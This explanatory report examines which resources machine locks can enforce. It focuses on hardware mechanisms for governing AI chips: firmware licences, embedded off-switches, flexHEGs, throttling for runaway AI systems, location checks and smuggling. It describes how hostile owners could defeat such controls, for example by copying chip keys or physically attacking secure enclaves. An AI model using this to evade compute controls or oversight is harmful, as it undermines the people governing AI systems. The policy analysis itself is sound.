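# Which resources can be locked by machines: compute, money and energy versus knowledge and force

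## What a machine lock is, and what a resource must be like to be locked

A machine lock is a mechanism that stops anyone from using a resource unless a stated condition holds. Padlocks and safes are old examples. Newer locks can enforce the terms of an agreement. Some car lenders fit a device that keeps the engine from starting while the borrower is behind on payments. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have considered using machine locks to enforce agreements between states, mainly on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. How well a lock can enforce such agreements depends on the resource. An engineer can build a chip that stops working in its owner's hands, and a bank can freeze a customer's account, but nobody can lock a formula that a rival has already memorised.

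Locks look attractive where trust and courts are both missing. Two governments, for example, might each accept a limit on some dangerous project if they could be sure the other would keep to it, but neither believes the other's word and no higher authority can punish cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI. They think verification is likely feasible given substantial political will, although the vast majority of the mechanisms they examine need years of research first. They do not cover enforcement. A government that detects a breach still has to respond to it, because a partner that expects no consequences has little reason to fear detection.

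Inside a country, the injured party can sue. In *Smart Liens* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo asked readers to imagine that their government had gone bankrupt, and whether anyone could then still enforce the payment of debts. Over the following years he worked out an answer, which was to build the terms of a contract into the property it covers.

### Lock, escrow, programmed sanction

*The Idea of Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1997) describes the vending machine as the ancestor of all smart contracts. The machine keeps the drink behind glass until the buyer pays, and it works commercially because breaking into it costs more than the till contains. This is a lock in the plainest sense, a barrier that opens when a condition (payment) is met.

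In escrow, a third party or a program holds an asset and either returns it or declares it forfeit, according to agreed conditions. With a tenant's deposit, for example, an independent scheme holds the money during the tenancy, returns it if the tenant leaves the flat in good order, and otherwise passes some of it to the landlord.

A programmed sanction is a penalty that a machine carries out when it registers a breach, with no further decision by a person. Szabo's example is a car bought on credit that starts only for someone with the right cryptographic key. This keeps thieves out, but it would also keep out a creditor trying to repossess the car, so the designer adds a back door for the bank. The back door gives the bank control of the keys only after the borrower has failed to pay for a certain period, and the final payment closes it permanently. Lenders later installed cruder devices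 that simply cut the starter. By 2014 these were in about 2 million vehicles, according to a *New York Times* figure repeated in KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* (2014). Cyrus reported on an American regulator's case against one loan servicer, in which cars allegedly sounded warnings for the first four days after a missed payment and would not start on the fifth. This is a programmed sanction if a machine runs through the timetable unprompted, but an ordinary sanction delivered by remote control if a clerk presses the button on the fifth day.

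The vending machine keeps the drink in the seller's cabinet until the buyer pays, whereas the borrower already has the car in the driveway. In this report, a lockable resource is one whose use a mechanism can stop while another party holds it. A control point is the place where someone other than the user can stop the use, such as a licence server, a bank ledger or a grid switch. A keyholder is the person or body that can open or close the lock. For the financed car, the control point is the lender's computer system and the keyholder is the lender.

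### What goes into an AI model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI (compute, data and algorithms). It adds the people who combine them and treats the trained model as the output.

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and developers measure a training run by the total number of FLOPs it uses. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Developers also need chips after training, because every answer a model gives takes computation, though running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips.

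Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure that trains it, written as source code or described in a paper. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example, since its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before.

Data is the material a model learns from. Much of it is text and images from the internet, and some of it is written or labelled by paid workers.

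Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model with ordinary software and enough chips, without paying for training.

Skilled people design the methods and keep large training runs from going wrong. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learned it by practice and could not fully write it down.

### Why compute is the usual candidate

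Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs because of four properties.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, large for early 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and fills an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another plant, and an observer who finds the building still does not know what the chips are doing.

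Compute is excludable, which means that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them. An intruder who breaks in over the network loses access once the owner notices.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The cluster just mentioned could perform at most 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so in ninety days it could not exceed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Real runs fall well short of the rated speed, so this figure is an upper bound, which is what a treaty limit requires. No comparable calculation exists for the talent of a research team.

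Compute comes through a concentrated supply chain. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. These shares can shift, but new competitors will probably still be slow to enter the market, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

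Sastry and colleagues grade every input, and the trained model, on the four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

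A "medium" grade for the excludability of algorithms is rough, because their owner can keep them private before publication but has little control over their use afterwards. Data, skilled people and trained models get the same grade, even though they behave very differently under a lock.

Sastry and colleagues treat chips as excludable because whoever possesses one can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. That is enough for a cloud company to cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But rivals who each own their chips need a way for an outsider to shut out the possessor. Sastry and colleagues list remote enforcement through hardware among their policy ideas, which they call exploratory. It does not follow from excludability as they define it.

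The argument that compute can be locked does not cover small models. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls compute detectable and quantifiable, but adds that people can often train and run less demanding models on widely available hardware.

### Rival and non-rival goods

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, separates two attributes of a good that underlie the contrast between chips and algorithms. A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. For example, a software company can keep its code from non-payers by encrypting it or by suing them.

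Most rival goods are also excludable. Romer gives a parking space at a shopping centre as an exception, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. His main example of a non-rival good is a design. Any number of factories can use it at once, and photocopying it costs almost nothing compared with the original work. The ability to add is rival because it belongs to a person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Skilled people are therefore rival, even though much of what they know is non-rival.

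Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for the non-rival inputs and X for the rival ones. A firm that builds a second, identical factory and works from the same design doubles its output, so for any factor λ

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Set λ to one half and the formula describes a lock on half of the factories. Output halves, the design stays intact, and production returns to its old level as soon as the lock opens. Romer also supposes that the firm had put 20,000 hours of engineering into its disk drive instead of 10,000, and so got 30 megabytes from each drive instead of 20 with the same plant and workers. By that arithmetic the firm could lose a third of its plant and still ship as much storage as before. A lock on rival inputs leaves this escape open. (The proportions hold for factories. A developer who lost half its chips would not end up with half a model; it could do half as much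 computation in the same time.)

### Six questions about a lock

Rivalry and the four properties of compute provide most of a test for whether a resource can be locked. Excludability has to be split up because the term covers several different ways a lock can fail. The six questions below and their arrangement are original to this reference.

1. Can a copy escape? A copy of a non-rival good works as well as the original, so a lock on the original does nothing about it. Sastry and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, call this the copy problem.

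2. Does use depend on continued supply or permission? A machine that needs electricity, fuel or a fresh code every month stops when the flow stops. If the holder needs nothing further after the first delivery, there is nothing left to withhold.

3. Is there a control point outside the user's hands? Dependence on a supply is no help to an outsider if the user owns the well.

4. How long would a substitute take? This sets the time that a lock can buy. A week may be plenty against a debtor and useless against a government with a ten-year programme.

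5. Does the lock survive a holder with physical possession? The holder has time, tools and privacy. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced states as the opponents of any verification scheme, which is a much harder standard than most commercial locks have to meet.

6. Can the machine observe the breach? A program can check a ledger entry or count operations. Intentions, good excuses and most of what happens in a closed room are out of its reach.

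Each answer affects the lock differently, so the answers can't be added up into a score. An escaped copy that needs no further supply defeats the lock, whatever the other answers are. A quick substitute only shortens the time for which the lock is useful. A machine that can't observe the breach may still hold the lock shut reliably, but it will do so at the wrong times.

### The financed car

A car can't be copied, and the lender can operate the lock from its own office. Whether the car needs the lender's permission to run depends on how the lock is designed. KCUR's report includes a photograph of a borrower typing a code into the device. If the car needs a new code for each payment period, it stops unless the lender provides one. If the lender instead has to send a signal to disable the car, it keeps running until the signal arrives, and a borrower who blocks the signal can keep driving.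 The same distinction applies to chip licences.

Finding a substitute may take an hour or several months. A lift from a neighbour is enough for one trip to work, but a borrower with a poor credit record may wait a long time for another car loan. Device manufacturers say that customers willingly accept the starter device because it gets them a nicer car, a smaller down payment or a lower interest rate. This claim appears in Szabo's blog post *smart contracts expand credit* (2006). The customers' willingness is somewhat doubtful, because lenders require the device from applicants with weak credit as a condition of the loan, according to Atta Krah (2023).

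The device's weak point is that the borrower keeps the car, so a competent mechanic could presumably bypass the wiring. Doing so is still a poor plan, because the lender can repossess the car. Many of the devices contain a satellite positioning unit, Atta Krah explains, which helps the lender find it, and the courts back the repossession agent. The lock saves the lender some trouble in ordinary cases, and the lender can rely on the state in hard ones, whereas rivals with no common ruler have only the lock.

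A lock can be triggered wrongly even when the breach looks easy to observe, as a missed payment does. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, sued the loan servicer USASF. It alleged that the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, and had sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times when borrowers were not in default or were already in touch about upcoming payments. By the bureau's count, at least 1,500 of the wrongful disablings came after the company had explicitly promised not to disable the car. The company went bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody contested these figures at trial. According to the bureau's case page, *USASF Servicing LLC*, a court in 2024 found the company liable by default for all five unfair practices and ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for consumers.

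Even a correct record would not have settled everything. Szabo had noted that a good design must allow for hardship, and that it would be rude to disable a car at 75 miles an hour. Atta Krah cites a report of a lender that shut off a woman's car while she was driving her asthmatic daughter to the emergency room. BloombergQuint's *Smart Contracts Don't Have to Be Dumb* (2016) asks how a computer should treat a borrower who misses a payment because he has caught the plague. The article draws its answer from the economist Oliver Hart's theory of incomplete contracts. Nobody can negotiate terms for every possible future, but the parties can agree in advance on who decides when something unforeseen happens. For a lock, this means choosing a keyholder with discretion. Szabo's 2006 post gives similar advice, recommending that certain important steps stay manual if the parties have access to a good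 legal system. Hostile states have no such system to settle disputes between them, and a keyholder with discretion would be the common authority they lack. They can try to divide the key among several parties, or accept a machine that sometimes makes the wrong decision.

### The recipe

In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer explains ideas by comparing an economy to a kitchen, where the supply of ingredients limits the cooking but everybody can use a good recipe at the same time. One of his examples is a change in the shape of coffee cups that let shops use one lid for small, medium and large, an idea that a shop owner can learn by seeing the cups.

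A recipe does badly on almost every test of whether a resource can be locked. A cook can copy it or remember it. After reading it once, she needs no further delivery or permission, so no control point exists. She possesses the recipe completely, because it is in her head, and no machine observes what she makes at home.

A secret recipe can be locked up, but only until an outsider learns it. While the owner keeps it in a safe, a competitor may need years to work out the dish by trial and error, or an afternoon if tasting it is enough. The safe doesn't stop a rival who already knows the method.

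Much of the case for governing AI through compute is that the methods spread, but they need something physical that can be controlled. Similarly, an outsider who can't stop a recipe from spreading may still be able to stop someone from cooking it, because the cook needs flour and a hot oven, and the gas company has a valve in the street. Closing the valve also prevents every other dish that needs the oven, and it doesn't work if the cook owns a wood stove.

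### Locks and bonds

A lock removes the ability to do something, while a bond only makes doing it expensive. A bond is an asset, often held in escrow, that a party forfeits if it breaks a promise, even if the asset is unrelated to that promise. Writers on smart contracts (software that secures an agreement over a network) often fail to distinguish the two. Szabo wanted to make breach "expensive (if desired, sometimes prohibitively so)", which covers both a fine and a steel door. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, a law review article, treats starter devices as an existing application of smart contracts, and these devices show how easily the two functions can be confused.

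The starter device is a lock on driving, because the borrower cannot drive. But the lender wants to be paid, and the device does not collect any money. The borrower can still default, and he loses the use of the car if he does. The car is therefore a bond for his promise to pay, and the starter device is the means of forfeiting that bond.

Locks and bonds fail in different ways. A borrower defeats a lock by getting around it, but he defeats a bond by deciding that he would rather lose the asset than keep the promise, and better hardware cannot prevent that. A lock also acts before any breach and needs to check only its own condition, so a vending machine can work without any test of whether the customer meant to steal. A bond is forfeited after a breach, so someone or something must first establish that one occurred.

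Bonds do have a wider range. The cook who knows the recipe cannot be locked out of it, but she can promise not to use it and place money in escrow. Money can be locked because it is rival and sits behind a control point, so it can back her promise about the recipe. How well the bond works depends on how likely somebody is to learn what she cooked.

The same chip can serve as a lock or a bond. It is a lock on training if its design prevents its use in a large training run. If it instead shuts down because its owner has broken a promise about cyberattacks, it is a bond, and the owner can still carry out any attack that does not need the chip. Locks and bonds also differ in how mistakes can be corrected. A keyholder who has closed a lock in error can reopen it, though the lost time can't be recovered. If a program has mistakenly paid a deposit to the other side, only that side can return it.

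## Chips: licences, off-switches and location checks

Intel sells some server processors with functions that stay switched off until the customer buys a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this service, Intel On Demand, as a commercial precedent for licensing AI chips. Few Intel customers have much reason to attack the lock, because they can pay for the extra functions. A state that has promised to limit its AI programme might have a very strong reason, and it would have physical access to the chips in its own data centres.

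### Offline licensing

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version of a lock on AI chips. The manufacturer adds it to the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. It relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. A regulator signs licences with a private key that it keeps to itself, and every chip holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one. The licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip then goes through these steps:

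1. On starting up, it looks in its memory for a licence. The licence must carry the chip's own identity number, a serial number higher than any the chip has used before, a sensible allowance and a signature that fits the public key.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and computes nothing.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
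4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for the next licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second would use them up in a little over six days.

The owner can keep the chip off the internet, send in its identity number by email and load the licences by hand. The regulator can stop the chip by withholding the next licence, just as a lender can withhold the next code for a financed car.

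How soon the chip then stops depends on how much work each licence covers. It stops sooner with short licences, but it has to record each one it uses in tamper-resistant memory, and Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence takes up one bit and the chip has a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days with 100 spare bits, or about three months with 20. Owners could also hoard licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

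Nvidia's product description of the H100 indicates that the chip already has the most important security features. It runs only correctly signed firmware and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie therefore estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, and that in the best case the lock could reach existing chips within a year. But someone has to install the update, so for chips already sold Petrie proposes requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty and of easy approval for future purchases. Those incentives work on a company that wants to keep buying chips legally, but they give a smuggler who already has the chips no reason to install the update.

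### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Firmware licensing depends on a few components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes addressing this weakness by spreading thousands of small, independent locks across the chip. Each lock controls a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

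Whenever the chip powers on, every block starts with an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorising body. The body signs a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls. Because the random number is new each time, old licences do not work, and the main version of the block needs no permanent record of them.

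An owner who wants to use the chip without permission must disable most of the blocks in Petrie's design without damaging the circuits around them. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would need 400 million transistors, only half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks store no secret that an attacker could read out, since a public key cannot be used for signing. Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block on each chip, some without any cryptography, in case one type has a flaw.

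The signing keys are then the weak spot. Anyone who steals them can license every chip, and if someone destroys all the copies, no chip will ever run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring independent parties to sign together, and making licences last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down compliant data centres.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret, well-funded project outside any government, with perhaps $1 billion to spend, that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Petrie calls a state that openly attacks chips in its possession the "ambitious" threat model. For an agreement between states, this is the ordinary case, and the countermeasures against it have been proposed but not built.

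### Locks that apply a rule

An agreement between states may need something finer than an on-off switch, such as a cap on the number of FLOPs in a training run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). These would seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it according to programmed rules. Because the device applies the rules itself, outsiders need to learn very little about the owner's work. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and blow a large number of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip. This programmed sanction is unusually harsh because nobody can undo it after a false alarm.

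Firmware updates can change a chip's rules after it has left the factory. Each update needs signatures from an agreed number of authorised parties, and the chip stops working if it goes without an update for, say, three months. The signatories could exploit this to force ever stricter rules on owners. To prevent that, Petrie and colleagues would let any owner return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This fallback weakens the lock somewhat, because a defiant owner could still run small clusters of chips when the signatories might want to shut it down completely by withholding updates.

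*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, continued this work. The secure processor could be built into new chips or added to existing ones. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adding it avoids the wait for a new design, and major changes to Nvidia's chips reportedly take about three years. It may also be the only way to cover countries that are not allowed to buy the newest chips. But an attacker may find an added processor easier to separate from the chip.

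*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a way to slow a chip by restricting its memory system. It is meant for cases where an AI system has slipped out of its operator's control but the chip also has other work to do, so a complete shutdown would be too drastic. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, shrinking the cache (a store of recently used data) to an eighth of its size slowed the phase in which a model reads a prompt by up to 80 per cent, but had almost no effect on the phase in which it writes its answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut the writing speed by 80 per cent and left the reading speed nearly unchanged. The chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, which is far less than a thousandth of a second.

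Throttling can delay a state but not lock it out, because chips running at a fifth of their speed can still finish the same job in five times the time. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip, even with physical access to it. This assumption is reasonable for a runaway program, but it does not cover a government with a laboratory.

| Design | Security claim | State of the work | Way into the stock of chips |
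|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Resists software attacks; physical attacks can succeed but are hard to repeat on thousands of chips | Paper design (2024) | Within a year where owners install it; stronger version in new chips after 2–4 years |
| Embedded off-switches | Attacker must defeat thousands of circuits on every chip | Paper design (2025) | New chips only, after years of design and manufacture |
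| Flexible guarantees | Aim to resist states; attainable level uncertain | Partial prototype under way in 2024; several years of research to follow | New chips after a redesign, or sooner as an added part |
| Throttling | Holds against software if nobody alters the chip | Simulation (2026) | New chips only |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and puts off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing among those that still need research and development. Most of the mechanisms it rates as highly feasible either monitor chips or support ordinary enforcement by officials.

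### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) that industrial-scale AI hardware contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies. At a critical moment, the bodies could stop signing to create what Buterin calls a soft pause, which would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years and give humanity time to prepare.

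Buterin's three bodies could only stop all the machines or none, because the same signatures would authorise every machine. A regulator using Petrie's licences could withhold them from one company's chips and keep everybody else's running. Buterin's scheme protects the participants from each other, since no bloc could disable a rival's data centres and keep its own open, but it can't be used to punish a single cheat. Because a machine needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could also begin a pause on its own, deliberately or through a failure in its office.

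Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a broader "Compute Pause Button" that combines licensing, caps on computation, a chip register, export controls and production limits. They concede that the hardware parts in particular are not ready to deploy.

Buterin's percentages depend on how many chips have the lock. If a fifth of the world's compute is in machines without it, the bodies can cut the total by at most 80 per cent, however well the lock works. To reach 99 per cent, they would need the lock in practically every data centre.

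### Finding a chip and stopping it

Lawmakers in Washington have so far concentrated on the more modest idea of requiring location checks for exported chips. In the usual method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

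The owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator could then assume the worst. It is a more serious problem if the owner copies the private key to a second chip, which can then answer in place of the first, so the method works only as long as the key stays hidden from the owner. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

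A regulator who learns in this way that 10,000 chips are in Shenzhen still can't turn them off. The check lets a machine detect one kind of breach, but it doesn't create a control point. It could be combined with one, either through a chip that limits its own operation in a forbidden place, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, or through a regulator refusing to license any chip that fails the check. Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip, because customers in another country can rent it. Separate American rules have covered such rentals since November 2026.

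### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, manufacturers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

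Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that the signal was the cheapest of these. The bill would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create an actual lock by requiring licences to operate advanced processors and having each processor verify its licence before it connects.

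Even the location requirement is not currently law. In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described it and related bills as under consideration. The head of one advocacy group told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 per cent.

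Nvidia has built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers, which collects data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, mainly to help data centres manage their equipment. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the tool cannot disable a chip or alter its behaviour remotely, and doubts that it will do much against smuggling, because it is voluntary and operators can decline to use it.

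Nvidia has since made the tool less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites people familiar with the terms who say that Nvidia began to require enrolment from cloud companies in the region that want to become official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider requirement for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will have to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

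Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as O'Gara and colleagues expected a single leading developer to use for training one model. If a provider refuses to enrol, Nvidia can withhold its next delivery or give it to someone else, but has no power over the chips the provider already has. A cloud company that needs new hardware every year therefore has good reason to comply, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment does not.

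### Objections to tracking and to off-switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster disputes this. He told Infobae that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the story. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, since it shows that Nvidia can collect location data from a large number of chips. But customers installed it themselves, so it has not been tested against owners who try to deceive the check, and the association still has a point about them.

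Nvidia has also argued that there is little smuggling to prevent. In October 2026 it called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That claim depends partly on numbers, and the available numbers are poor. It is also a reason to doubt how much a lock on exported chips could achieve, and supporters of such locks should take it more seriously than they usually do.

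Nvidia's objection to off-switches is more fundamental. In a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*). Petrie and colleagues can answer the charge of secrecy, because they would publish the entire flexHEG design for anyone to audit, and the device would send nothing out without the owner's permission. They can't answer the objection to kill switches so easily, because publishing the design doesn't remove the switch, and an attacker who destroyed the signing keys could shut down every data centre that depends on those keys.

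In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, contained backdoors. Nvidia denied that it did. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, according to security specialists, engineers can build location checks without weakening a chip or exposing its owner's data. They may be right about location checks, but licences pose a separate risk to Chinese buyers. If Washington signs the licences, it can switch off the chips in any dispute, including one unrelated to AI.

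The designers propose dividing the key, but this is awkward with only two governments. If a licence needs both signatures, each government can shut down the other's chips whenever it likes. If it needs only one, each will license its own chips and the lock will restrain neither. They could add a third keyholder and require two signatures out of three, but they would have to find someone both trusted to cast the deciding vote in every dispute between them.

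### A hostile owner

O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish three kinds of attacker. Some spend little and don't want to be caught. Others spend heavily but also want to avoid detection. The most dangerous, such as a government that has decided to leave a treaty, spend heavily and don't care who notices.

Nvidia's own attempt to lock a chip is not encouraging. In February 2021 it released a graphics card that roughly halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. The following month the company accidentally published a test driver without the restriction. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash offered a program that restored full speed on the restricted cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter was no longer needed.

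Petrie thinks a licence would be simpler to build than the mining limiter, and would avoid one source of error, because it only has to count cycles and doesn't need to recognise what the chip is working on. The more important lesson of the limiter is that one mistake or one clever program unlocked the chips for every owner at once. Petrie therefore worries most about attacks that are easy to repeat on thousands of chips. An attack that takes a specialist a week per chip would hardly help an owner who needs 20,000.

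Modern processors offer protected environments that are meant to keep data and keys secret even from the person running the machine. In 2025 several university teams reported that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat these environments on current Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment. One team found that the weakness also undermined Nvidia's system for confidential computing, which Nvidia's location software draws on. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks of this sort, but an owner who wants to escape a treaty would have the access needed to carry them out.

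These results weaken the case for any lock that relies on existing protected environments, including the quickest options. They do not show that Petrie's embedded blocks would fail, because the researchers attacked server processors with a different design, and the blocks have no stored secret to steal. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering, potentially by states, as an open research problem.

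### Smuggled chips

Most public figures on smuggling are in dollars, and they measure different things. The *Financial Times* found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China within three months in 2025, according to Transformer. American prosecutors have filed charges alleging the smuggling of $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in one case and billions of dollars' worth of AI chips in another. The non-profit C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, but this is a minimum because it counted only shipments it could document.

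C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. That figure, which Tom's Hardware repeats, covers everything the company bought and is not an estimate of smuggling. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted any of the hardware, and the company denies wrongdoing.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the company loses sight of its "customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. None of these sources gives a reliable count of the smuggled chips, so nobody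 can say with much confidence what share of China's computing power they provide.

Licensing would make smuggling much less attractive, since a buyer in Shenzhen would pay for a chip that stopped working within days or weeks. A location check alone would leave the buyer with a working chip. Either measure would have to be in place before a chip was smuggled, so neither would affect the smuggled chips already in China.

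### Chips without a lock

The same is true of a far larger number of legally bought chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older data-centre chips will keep working for a substantial period after new ones come with governance mechanisms, and that a significant part of the world's compute will be outside any such regime during that time.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how long this might last. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. Suppose that this pace continues, that every new chip has a lock from some starting date, and that owners keep all their old ones. After t months the unlocked share of the total is

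2^(−t/10).

The unlocked share falls to 10 per cent after about 33 months and to 1 per cent after about 66. Petrie expected manufacturers to need another two to four years before they could ship chips with a hardware lock. If that is right, Buterin's bodies would have to wait roughly five to seven years before they could cut world compute by 90 per cent, and about seven and a half to nine and a half years before they could cut it by 99 per cent. The unlocked share would fall faster if old chips wore out or their owners accepted a firmware update, and more slowly if growth slackened. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says it is unclear whether growth can continue at this rate after 2030, when AI might need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

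The calculation also implies a limit to how far a pause could reduce compute. On these assumptions, the chips still unlocked after 33 months are the entire stock from the starting date, now a tenth of the total only because the total has grown tenfold. A 90 per cent cut would therefore return the world to the compute it had when the first locked chip left the factory. If that was already enough for the dangerous project, the pause would come too late to prevent it.

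Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips. Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres is close to zero, according to an August 2026 company statement reported in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American law can compel Nvidia to put a lock in its products but can't compel Huawei to do the same, so a lock that covered Chinese chips would need China's consent. China would presumably ask for the same control over American chips.

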